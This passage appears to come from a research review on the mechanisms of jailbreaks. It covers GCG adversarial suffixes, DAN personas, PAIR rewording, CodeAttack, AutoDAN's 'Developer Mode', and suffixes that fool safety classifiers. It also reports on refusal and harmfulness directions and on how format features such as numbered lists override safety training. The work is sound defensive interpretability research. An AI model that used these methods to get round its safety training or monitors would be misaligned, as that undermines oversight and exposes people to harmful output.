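They also suggest two reasons a model might register a request as harmful and still answer. Safety training may never have taught it to refuse in an unusual format, such as JSON, or its tendency to follow instructions may outweigh its tendency to refuse. The second explanation fits GCG strings better, because they don't change the answer's format and, in Llama-2-7B, they strongly raise the signal to comply.

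### Other attacks, and recognition during the reply

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B under three successful jailbreaks: DAN, which assigns the model a persona without restrictions; PAIR, which rewords the request; and CodeAttack, which hides it in code. The researchers used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to find the directions. Like Zhao and colleagues, they took the harmfulness direction from the end of the user's text and the refusal direction from the template tokens.

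They also computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. For harmfulness, they subtracted the average activation on harmless replies from the average on harmful ones, which they obtained by removing the refusal direction so that the model would comply. For refusal, they subtracted the average on harmful replies from the average on refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 27, the three attacks had clearly different effects:

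| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

DAN fits the second hypothesis, in which the model registers the harm but does not refuse. CodeAttack fits the first, since its prompts look much like harmless ones on both measures. No single account explains all successful jailbreaks, which is a good reason not to infer the effect of GCG strings from that of other attacks.

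PAIR differs from the other attacks because the refusal signal is high and the model still complies. Chua and colleagues write that all three attacks suppress one or both signals before the reply begins, but they also write that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, which the PAIR result contradicts. Layer 27 is close to the end of the model, so the signal there might come too late to affect the first word. It's also possible that the direction picks up something other than refusal in reworded requests.

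During the reply, the harmfulness signal rose for all three attacks, though less for CodeAttack. The model seems to register that the text it is writing is harmful, even in cases where it had not registered the prompt as harmful. But a signal during the reply doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful, because the answer may spell out what the request had disguised. Chua and colleagues also measured each attack at the reply token where its signal peaked, which favours high values, although they treated harmless replies the same way. Refusal phrases in a reply can also raise the signal without any recognition of harmful content. Ball and colleagues saw this with a jailbreak that tells the model to refuse first and then comply, where the harmfulness similarity rose during the opening refusal and fell once the answer began.

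Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that harmful prompts would activate both directions. For each harmful prompt, the loss includes

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities with the two directions and $m$ is a target level. With $m$ = 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.6 on harmfulness and 0.1 on refusal has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal. The same kind of loss applies during the reply. The average success rate of four jailbreak attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5-7B.

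This result would support the second hypothesis if the training had worked by connecting an existing harm signal to refusal. But the two terms of the loss are separate, so each raises its own signal whether or not the other signal is present. The training also included ordinary refusal examples. The lower success rate shows that the combination protects the models, but not whether it does so by linking harm to refusal.

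Chua and colleagues left out GCG because, they said, Arditi and colleagues had already analysed such attacks, but that analysis tracked only the refusal direction. None of these studies has therefore measured both harmfulness and refusal for successful GCG strings while checking that the harmfulness score comes from a position the string can affect. GCG strings could resemble DAN, with harm registered and refusal low, or CodeAttack, with both low. It is also unknown whether the harm signal rises during the reply to a GCG prompt. This seems likely, since the reply tokens can attend to both the unaltered harmful request and the harmful text already written.

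### A measurement that would decide the matter

A decisive test would compare harmful and harmless requests with the same string after both. At each position $i$ in the string and the template, one would compute

$$\Delta_i(s) = \hat v \cdot \left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{harmful}+s} - \bar h_i^{\,\text{harmless}+s}\right)$$

where $\hat v$ is the unit harmfulness direction, $s$ is the string, and each $\bar h$ is an average activation. Because both averages come from the same token with the same string, any effect of the gibberish itself cancels out.

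Suppose that, without a string, harmful requests score 6 on average and harmless ones 1. With the string, they score 3 and −2. A detector with a fixed threshold of 3.5 would now miss the harmful requests. But the gap between the two averages is still 5, so the activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests as well as before. If the scores with the string were 3 and 2.5 instead, the gap would be 0.5, and little of the distinction would have reached that position along this direction. Most of the studies measure only the score for harmful requests, which is 3 in both cases, so their results can't distinguish the two.

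The comparison needs random strings and failed GCG strings of the same length, with successful attacks counted separately. Training a new classifier at each position would also help, in case the string moves the harm information into a different direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of harm, so a single average direction could also miss some of that information.

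How well harmfulness can be distinguished from refusal also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate clearly only in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. In the middle layers, a drop in activation along one direction would therefore also appear as a drop along the other. Measuring in the late layers avoids this problem, but the model's reply may already be determined by then.

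Testing whether the model uses a gap in the activations requires an intervention. Researchers would restore the harmfulness component at the string's tokens and the template tokens to its level without an attack, leave the refusal component alone, and check whether the refusal signal returns in later layers. If it does, and random vectors of the same length don't have this effect, the string was suppressing refusal by weakening the harmfulness component. If the harmfulness component was never low and only restoring the refusal component brings refusal back, the model registered the harm and the string acted on a later step.

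Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, already does something close to this for individual prompts. In one example on Llama-3.1-8B, an AutoDAN prompt put the model in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire illegal firearms. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature at a template token that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature at a punctuation mark that responds to harmless requests for code. The attack seems to have hidden the harm and added a false sign of harmlessness. LOCA has to stretch the plain request to the length of the jailbreak prompt, which makes the pairing of tokens somewhat arbitrary. An adversarial suffix leaves the request unchanged, so the request's tokens match exactly, and a failed suffix of the same length could supply counterparts for the suffix tokens.

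The reply-inversion test could serve as a check on behaviour, but it would need a change. GCG strings make agreeing words more likely, and in the original test "Certainly" is the answer that indicates harm, so a string could produce it without the model registering anything. To avoid this, a second version could ask whether the request is safe, with "Certainly" for safe and "No" for unsafe. A model that registers the harm should answer "Certainly" to the first question and "No" to the second, while a model that the string merely pushes towards agreement would answer "Certainly" to both.

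Qwen 1.8B and Llama-2-7B would be good models to start with, because GCG strings weakened the main refusal heads in Qwen but left the strongest one in Llama almost untouched. The harm signal may well get through in only one of them.

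## What the tokens of the string mean to the model

An adversarial suffix looks like random text, but its effect depends on which tokens it contains. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that an optimized suffix removed the refusal signal, while random strings of the same length left it high. The model may extract some meaning from the tokens, such as a topic or a garbled instruction. Or the tokens may simply produce vectors that push the activations away from refusal, without any meaning that could be put into words.

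Much of the evidence comes from strings unrelated to refusal. Researchers used GCG or a closely related method to find strings that make models produce ordinary text, then analyzed the tokens in those strings.

### Gibberish that produces a chosen text

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for 20-token gibberish prompts that, without any accompanying request, make a model write a sentence chosen in advance. They took 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and AdvBench's collection of harmful statements, and counted an attempt as successful only if the reply contained the target word for word.

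| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Harmful statements were the easiest targets, so Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training may not cover gibberish prompts. But the AdvBench and Wikipedia sentences were also more predictable to the models than the headlines and emails, which could explain much of the difference in success rates. When the targets were random tokens, the success rate fell below 3%. Gibberish seems to lead a model towards text that already has a fairly high probability under the model.

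On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also appeared in its target, and sharing more tokens did not significantly improve success. However, prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained pieces such as "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The models had probably learned in pre-training what kind of text accompanies such words. A human can recognise the meaning of these tokens, although they describe the source of the sentence rather than its subject.

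Successful gibberish prompts made Llama-2-7B more likely to produce the target sentence than a plain instruction to repeat it did. On Wikipedia targets, the average loss per token was 0.60 with gibberish and 1.9 with the instruction, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.55 and 0.15. The instruction's higher loss may partly reflect the chat model's tendency to write a polite preamble before it repeats anything. For Vicuna-7B, the instruction worked better, with a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.26 for gibberish.

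A search will put the target answer in the string if that lowers the loss. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) searched for strings that would make one particular model answer a request for a random number with a chosen number, such as 314, so that its owner could recognise the model. Ordinary GCG produced strings containing the number as digits, partly spelled out, in partial Roman numerals or in another language. When *TRAP* barred digits and number words, the search still found strings that worked, so recognisable content can help the search but isn't necessary.

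### Gibberish that replaces a readable prompt

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for garbled prompts that have the same effect as readable ones. They sampled 100 replies $d_i$ to a readable prompt $p^*$, then used GCG to find a prompt $p$ that made those replies as likely as possible. The remaining difference between the two prompts is

$$\hat d(p^*, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

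This estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the replies that the two prompts produce. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the garbled twin had a divergence of 4.4, so the sampled replies were typically about 80 times less likely under the twin than under the original. GPT-4 read the same replies and guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" That guess had a divergence of 16.3, so the replies were typically about 12 million times less likely under it than under the original.

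Melamed and colleagues repeated this for 100 prompts on Vicuna-7B. Searches that started from GPT-4's guess found a better prompt than the guess in 92% of cases, and searches that started from arbitrary tokens did so in 54%. However, the measure depends on the exact wording of replies, so a paraphrase can score badly.

The twins contain readable fragments. The twin of a prompt about problems arising from AI includes "problem", "caused", "use" and "AI" among pieces of text in other languages. Some of these words are probably left over from the start of the search, since "caused" appears in GPT-4's guess but not in the original prompt. A relevant word in an optimized string is therefore weak evidence that the search selected it for its meaning.

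Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested comprehension more directly. They shuffled the words of a passage, inserted exclamation marks, and searched for token changes that made Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B more likely to translate the result back into the original. They then gave models the garbled passage with a readable question about it. Some passages described invented entities, so models could not answer from memory, and others were simple maths problems. As a control, they used the shuffled text from before the search.

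| Questions answered correctly | Original passage | Shuffled passage | Optimized passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, the two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Maths problems, the two search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Maths problems, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled passages contain all the original words, so picking out keywords can't explain the gain from optimization. On maths problems, where the relations between words matter more, the models still lost much of their accuracy.

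Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on 1,000 garbled instructions and their answers. The resulting models won 49.7% of comparisons with models trained on readable instructions. But a model can learn a lot from the answers alone. On a mixed benchmark, Llama-3-8B scored 0.547 after training on garbled instructions, 0.516 on empty ones and 0.557 on readable ones. Llama-3-70B scored 0.748, 0.631 and 0.760, and its larger gap between garbled and empty instructions is better evidence that the garbled text carried usable content.

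To see how models process such text, Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time from Llama-3-8B's input and measured the change in the final layer at the last position. Removing words from the original passage usually had a larger effect than removing the added noise. They also found that the activations for garbled and original passages became more alike as the model processed the question, and concluded that the model was inferring the right word order. This second result is less convincing because both prompts end with the same question, so their activations would probably converge somewhat anyway.

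These searches selected strings that conveyed particular content. A jailbreak search only has to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and the request beside the string already supplies the topic. The results show that models can extract content from gibberish, so it is plausible that jailbreak strings also contain some.

### Removing, replacing and reordering tokens

Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of their working prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Reordering was slightly less damaging, but moving four tokens still broke over 95%. These results suggest that most of a string's tokens matter, not just a few useful words among noise. However, the test required an exact match, so even a small change in the reply counted as a failure.

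Removing all punctuation broke 97% of the prompts, but removing any two tokens was almost as damaging, so this is weak evidence that punctuation plays a special role. A fair comparison would remove the same number of other tokens. If punctuation does matter more, the reason may not be its meaning, since punctuation marks often act as attention sinks. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* traces the effect of sinks in adversarial suffixes to the refusal direction.

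Melamed and colleagues' garbled twins seemed to depend on nearly all of their tokens, though the researchers had expected some to be safe to ignore. When they replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word, the replies generally changed more for the twins than for readable prompts.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a milder conclusion. They studied six Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using ten-token prompts that each made a model produce an exact continuation. On Pythia-6.9B, they could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation, and the shortened prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar items made up 47% of the deleted tokens but 24% of the remaining tokens.

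Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried 10,000 common tokens as substitutes at each remaining position. Half of the tokens had no more than 15 substitutes that preserved the continuation, and these were often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, although some token had to be present in each of those positions. The researchers call the first group keywords and the second fillers.

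The two studies are compatible because Melamed and colleagues measured any change in the probabilities of the replies, while Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether the most likely continuation stayed the same. A marker for an unknown word may also be more disruptive than the best of 10,000 ordinary tokens.

Token order also matters, but its effect varies by model. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the prompts for Pythia-6.9B, the continuation's overlap with the original was only 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. Melamed and colleagues shuffled both garbled twins and their readable originals. Shuffling disturbed the original more in nearly every pair on the Pythia models, but on Mistral-7B it disturbed the twin more in about three-quarters of pairs.

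Rakotonirina and colleagues found that readable text also contains dispensable tokens and is sensitive to token order. On average, they could delete 61% of its tokens without losing the continuation, and shuffling the rest destroyed the continuation as thoroughly as it did with gibberish.

The last token of a prompt was by far the hardest to delete or replace. It usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the continuation, even when the earlier tokens made no sense together. An adversarial suffix can't pair directly with the start of the reply in this way, because template tokens come between them.

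However, attack tokens work better near the end of the input when a classifier's answer is computed from the last position. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tested ten GCG tokens against a version of Pythia-1.4B that classifies film reviews. The attack succeeded 97% of the time when the tokens were at the end, 58% when they were nine-tenths of the way through, and 26% when they were at the start. In chat models, Eddoubi and colleagues found that strings placed after the request had no consistent advantage over strings placed before it.

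None of these deletion and shuffling tests used strings that jailbreak a model. Jailbreak strings may keep working after more changes, since any harmful answer counts as a success, not just one exact sentence. But random edits to the prompt do make GCG attacks fail more often. A direct test would delete or replace each token of a working suffix and record both the refusal signal and the reply. If a few tokens accounted for most of the drop in refusal, researchers could look for what those tokens have in common.

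### A word from the chat template

The closest existing test is on automated essay grading. In *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) predicted the grade from Llama-3.1-8B's activations well before the model wrote it, with a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. They identified a direction associated with the highest grade and used GCG to find suffixes that increased activation along it. They then deleted every token whose removal increased the gain in grades or reduced it by less than 1%.

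The three best suffixes were partly readable. They contained words of praise and, near the beginning, the word "user", which Llama's chat template uses to label the user's turn. In a test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, deleting that word sharply reduced the gain in grades. Yamamura and Ganguli suggest that the word makes the model treat the text after it as the user's own opinion instead of part of the essay.

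To test whether the template was responsible, they fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B twice on about two million conversations. One version kept the original template, and the other replaced "user" with a new special token that appeared nowhere else. The suffixes raised grades far less in the second version. Since the training was otherwise identical, this is strong evidence that the template gave "user" its effect. The new template may not remove the weakness altogether, because the test reused the old suffixes and a new search might find others that work.

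The words of praise seem to work through their ordinary meaning. When Yamamura and Ganguli replaced them with antonyms, the model gave lower grades. These suffixes therefore combine a token that changes who appears to be speaking with tokens that express a judgment. This is the clearest case of optimized tokens carrying meaning. But the task made such tokens easy to find, because English has many words for a good essay and the search could use only ordinary keyboard characters. GCG strings that suppress refusal may work quite differently.

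### Concepts in the activations before the reply

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) looked for content in jailbreak strings without interpreting the tokens. They defined 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, and had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. They computed a vector for each pair by taking the difference between the average activations on the two sets of stories.

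They then ran a faster version of GCG on 520 AdvBench requests in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared activations at the last template token with and without the suffix. For each concept vector $v$ they computed

$$\Delta c = \cos(\bar h_{\text{request}}, v) - \cos(\bar h_{\text{request + suffix}}, v)$$

where each $\bar h$ is an average over all requests. A positive value means that the suffix moved the average activation away from the first concept in the pair and towards its opposite. In all three models, the largest shifts included moves from safe concepts towards unsafe ones, such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and pursuing a proxy for the real goal. These shifts were present before the model had written a word.

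In Qwen3-8B, the third-largest shift was from rejecting harmful requests written in cipher to fulfilling them. Any string that weakens refusal would produce this shift, because the two sides of the pair differ in whether someone refuses or complies. This is a simpler explanation than the model treating the gibberish as an encoded message. The shift towards helping with bioweapons was almost as large, 0.190 compared with 0.193, although most AdvBench requests have nothing to do with bioweapons.

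Some of Llama-3.1-8B's largest shifts are also hard to connect with the requests, such as those from inclusive to exclusive design and from guilt to innocence. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high reading on one vector may come from a nearby or correlated direction. Some of the shift may also come from adding any gibberish, because they compared each request with and without the suffix. Repeating the measurement with random strings, and with the same suffixes after harmless requests, would help distinguish these explanations.

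The size of the largest shift poorly predicts how often the attack succeeds. It was almost the same in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but the attack worked about four times as often on Llama.

| Model | Attack success | Largest shift in cosine | Mean harm score | After concept steering | After random steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | 0.202 | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 0.152 | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
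| Gemma-2-9B | 9.8% | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

The last two columns give the results of an intervention. Scherbakov and colleagues took the five concepts with the largest shifts in a late layer and, using one vector at a time, pushed the activation at the last template token back towards the safe side by half the activation's length. StrongREJECT's classifier scored the replies from 0 to 1 for harm. Random vectors of the same length reduced the score about a third as much as the concept vectors in Qwen3-8B and had little effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering caused almost no refusals on 100 harmless instructions.

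The random control makes this good evidence that these directions affect whether a GCG attack succeeds in Qwen and Llama. It is weaker evidence that the string works through the named concepts, because a strong push towards refusal could stop an attack regardless of how the string produced compliance.

### Shared neurons in safety classifiers

Different gibberish strings can activate the same components inside a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* found that, in four classifiers from the BERT family, separate GCG searches converged on the same small set of interpretable MLP neurons.

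The signal forms at the string's tokens in early MLP layers and reaches other positions through those tokens' attention keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a token receives. Studying only attention would therefore reveal how the signal spreads but not where it originates.

Such neurons may detect features that have little to do with harm. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that safety classifiers often rely too heavily on keywords that happen to correlate with the labels in their training data. A gibberish string could activate neurons for cues of this kind without forming a sentence or even a recognisable word. The classifier would then consistently treat the string as a sign that the text is safe, even though a reader could recover no meaning from the tokens.

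Researchers don't yet know whether chat models behave the same way. The GCG strings that Ben-Tov and colleagues fitted on Gemma-2-2B would be a good test. If the strings that work on many requests activated the same early neurons, and random and failed strings did not, chat models would probably share the mechanism. Zeroing those neurons at the string's positions would then show whether the attacks depend on them.

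### Why the search produces gibberish

GCG is very unlikely to end on a readable string, because its loss doesn't reward readability and readable strings are extremely rare. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama-2, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. Natural prompts in Cherepanova and Zou's data had an average log perplexity of 4.1 on Llama-2-7B, roughly equivalent to 60 plausible choices for each token. This implies something like $10^{36}$ natural-looking strings of that length, or one in every $10^{54}$ possible strings.

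The search method makes this even less likely. GCG changes one token at a time, and most single swaps break a grammatical sentence, so moving from one readable sentence to another usually means passing through unreadable ones. The string's length is also fixed, so the search must fill every position even if fewer tokens would work. Rakotonirina and colleagues and Yamamura and Ganguli both give this as the likely reason for the redundant tokens in their strings.

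Gibberish prompts reuse a few tokens, such as "wiki", but overall they are about as improbable as random tokens. Their average log perplexity on Llama-2-7B was 11.7, compared with 11.6 for random strings. A filter that rejects improbable text can therefore catch them, which is one reason attackers became interested in readable strings.

### What a readability constraint changes

One way to get readable strings is to add a term for the string's own probability to the loss:

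$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i \mid p) \; - \; \gamma \log P(p)$$

The first term measures how well the string $p$ produces the desired replies $d_i$, the second penalises improbable strings, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of that penalty. Suppose a gibberish string scores 2 on the first term and has a negative log probability of 230, while a readable string scores 3 and has 82. With $\gamma$ = 0.001, the totals are 2.23 and 3.08, so the search, which minimises the total, selects the gibberish. With $\gamma$ = 0.01, they are 4.30 and 3.82, so it selects the readable string even though that string is worse at producing the desired replies.

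Melamed and colleagues tested how a readability requirement affects the search for their garbled twins. Adding a penalty for unreadable text improved the match for only 30% of prompts. Restricting the vocabulary to common English tokens, which excluded about 15,000 of the 32,000, made no significant difference. The search thus doesn't seem to need the strange characters found in optimized strings, but it does benefit from being free to combine tokens ungrammatically.

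Other methods, such as AutoDAN and PAIR, keep the text readable throughout the search. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm that recombines readable prompts and keeps the most successful. Both methods can change more than one token at a time, so their intermediate prompts don't have to be broken sentences. Their prompts can also use a role, a story or an argument, and may alter the request itself, which a GCG suffix leaves unchanged.

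### Whether readable strings act in the same way

Readable and gibberish attacks can both lower the refusal signal and draw attention away from the request. But these effects occur late in the process, and different causes could produce them.

Several results suggest differences earlier on. GCG strings hijack attention more strongly than handcrafted jailbreaks do. In Llama-2-7B, GCG and the readable attack GPTFuzz affected the refusal and agreement heads in different proportions. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite earlier work in which machine-generated and natural prompts often activated different pathways through a model's layers, even though deletion and shuffling affected both kinds similarly.

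*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* compared 35 attack methods on a larger scale, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt tokens whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were highly accurate on attack methods in their training data but much less accurate on new ones. The researchers concluded that different methods work through different features of the prompt.

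Poor transfer is not enough to establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. A probe can learn signs of success specific to one method, such as a phrase that its better prompts share, without detecting what makes the model comply. Two methods could therefore succeed for the same reason and still need different probes. An intervention would be more informative, such as restoring whatever a GCG string changed and checking whether the same repair also stops a readable attack.

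Existing readable and unreadable attacks also differ in length and position, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of readability. A better experiment would find readable and unreadable suffixes of equal length and success rate, and place both after the same requests. Attention knockout at the template tokens, dominance scores and projections onto the refusal direction would then show whether readability itself changes how a suffix acts inside the model. For now, the evidence favours a partly shared effect of both kinds of suffix on refusal and attention.

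## Why some strings work on almost any request

Strings that GCG optimizes for a single request often work on others too, but how many others varies widely. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured each string's universality, the share of harmful requests on which it succeeded. On Gemma-2-2B, most of these strings worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60% (roughly 150 to 440 requests).

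In other models, too, some strings work on more requests than others. Arditi and colleagues fitted 100 strings on Qwen 1.8B, each to a single request, and one stood out for working on a wide range of requests. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied four models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and noticed strings that failed on the request they were fitted to but worked on others (*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, 2025).

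A universal string is usually made by fitting it to several requests at once, but one request is sometimes enough. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared one string fitted to ten requests with ten strings fitted to one request each. At least one single-request string was more universal than the ten-request string in all three runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B and in two of three on Llama-3.1-8B, but in none on Gemma-2-2B.

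All the Gemma strings faced the same 741 requests, so easy requests can't explain why one string does better than another. Some of the variation may come from unfinished searches, because Ben-Tov and colleagues ran 300 searches on Gemma-2-2B and took the other strings from intermediate rounds. Researchers have also proposed that universal strings may carry a feature that dominates the reply, or that they may hijack attention unusually strongly.

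### Strings that carry a reply format

*Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024; earlier titled *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too*) argues that some strings work on almost any request because they carry a dominant feature. In the paper, a feature is a property that a string can give to replies on any topic, such as a format. If it is strong enough, it overrides the features of the request, including those that would normally lead to a refusal.

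Zhao and colleagues used only harmless data in their first experiment. They took 1,000 requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and had a model answer them either in verse (the Poem set) or in numbered points (the Structure set). They used GPT-4 to filter out anything harmful. For each set, they then searched for a single suffix that would make a model give those answers. Some suffixes consist of ordinary tokens, and others of free vectors, which replace token vectors but match no actual token, so nobody could type them.

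The researchers tested each suffix on 500 harmless requests, to see whether the format carried over, and on 520 harmful ones from AdvBench. People checked the formats, and GPT-4 judged the answers to the harmful requests.

| Model and kind of suffix | Poem: harmless replies in verse | Poem: attack success | Structure: harmless replies in points | Structure: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, tokens | 87.2% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 67.8% |
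| Mistral-7B, tokens | 74.2% | 66.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, free vectors | 94.2% | 3.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, free vectors | 83.8% | 5.4% | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-7B, free vectors | 92.8% | 89.0% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, free vectors | 94.6% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

The Structure suffixes show that a string can break a model's safety training even if the search for it used no harmful requests or answers. The results on Llama-2-7B are stronger evidence of this than those on Mistral and Vicuna, because Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers without a suffix, while the other two models answer some harmful requests without one.

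On Llama-2-7B, the Poem and Structure token suffixes controlled the format of harmless replies equally well, but only the Structure suffix led to harmful answers. Controlling the format of harmless replies is therefore not enough to make a suffix work as a jailbreak. One possible reason is that a model can refuse in verse, whereas a numbered list more or less presupposes an answer. If so, the Structure suffix works more because its format leaves little room for a refusal than because it controls format strongly.

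### Measuring which part dominates

Zhao and colleagues give a different reason, based on the model's last hidden state, the vector from which it computes the next word. They recorded this vector for the request alone ($H_p$), for the suffix alone ($H_s$) and for the two together ($H_{p+s}$). They then computed the Pearson correlation between the combined vector and each of the other two:

$$r(u, v) = \frac{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)(v_k - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (v_k - \bar v)^2}}$$

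The sums run over the vectors' coordinates, and $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the coordinate averages. In a made-up example, the request alone gives (1, 1, −1, −1), the suffix alone gives (1, −1, 1, −1), and the two together give (4, −2, 2, −4). The combined vector has a correlation of 0.95 with the suffix and 0.32 with the request, so the suffix dominates.

In Llama-2-7B, the vector for a harmful request combined with the Poem suffix had a correlation of 0.95 with the vector for the request alone. With the Structure suffix, the combined vector correlated more strongly with the suffix (0.78) than with the request. By this measure, GCG strings fitted to single requests also had a lot of influence, while a row of 20 exclamation marks had almost none.

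These figures are consistent with a dominant feature, but they may partly reflect the outcome itself, because the last hidden state mainly encodes the next word. If the model is about to write "I cannot" both with and without the Poem suffix, the two vectors will be similar whatever the suffix did in earlier layers. Likewise, if a suffix makes the model start a list both with and without a request, those two vectors will be similar. A correlation in earlier layers, before the model has selected a first word, would be better evidence that dominance determines the outcome.

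### Features in suffixes from harmful data

In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues instead fitted suffixes to 1,000 harmful requests and their answers, then attached the suffixes to harmless requests to see what the replies had in common. Their token suffix for Llama-2-7B worked on 77.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with 76.7% for the best of 1,000 GCG strings.

Several of these suffixes gave harmless replies a recognisable style. The token suffix produced bullet points in 78.4% of them. One free-vector suffix turned replies towards basic programming, and another made them repeat phrases. For these two, the correlation was above 0.8 with the suffix and below 0.3 with the request, which was more lopsided than for either suffix from harmless data.

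The style may still be a by-product. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the bullet points come from the harmful answers, many of which give step-by-step instructions. Another free-vector suffix worked on 93.5% of harmful requests, but only 23.8% of its harmless replies had the story-telling style the researchers had noticed, so that style can't explain the suffix's success on most requests. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some suffixes produced no style they could recognise.

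It is also uncertain how far the result applies to GCG strings. Zhao and colleagues fitted their suffixes to complete answers, so the suffixes could pick up the answers' format. GCG fits a string only to an opening sentence, so its strings are less likely to carry a format for the whole reply.

### The same features in training data

If a format can override safety when a string introduces it, training on that format might too. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on five sets of 1,000 harmless examples and measured how often they then answered harmful requests. Two of the sets were Poem and Structure. The researchers made two more by attaching the repetition and programming suffixes to harmless requests and collecting the replies. The fifth was a random sample from Alpaca. None of the models gave harmful answers before fine-tuning.

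| Harmless training data | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Poem | 14.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Structure | 80.4% | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| Repetition | 89.0% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| Programming | 52.3% | 91.9% | 99.2% |

Poem and Structure differ here as they did when used as suffixes, which is good evidence that the difference comes from the formats, not from an accident of the search. But the mechanism could be simpler than a dominant feature. A uniform format probably gives the replies similar openings, and Qi and colleagues found that most of Llama-2's safety depended on its predictions for the first few tokens. Training on a thousand similar openings may overwrite those predictions.

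*When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) supports the link between style and safety with evidence from ordinary text. Jailbreak requests succeeded more often when they included style patterns unrelated to the harmful content. Fine-tuning on a particular style made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks in that style. The paper's remedy is to add a small amount of safety data in the same styles, which suggests that the weakness comes from a gap in training. A model that has rarely seen refusals in some format may have learned to refuse only in other formats.

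### Hijacking strength as a predictor

Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for the explanation in attention. They computed a dominance score for each of 350 of their Gemma strings on 30 harmful requests. The score is the string's share of what attention adds at the last template token. A string's hijacking strength in a layer is its average score in that layer across the requests. Computing it takes one pass through the model for each prompt, without generating a reply.

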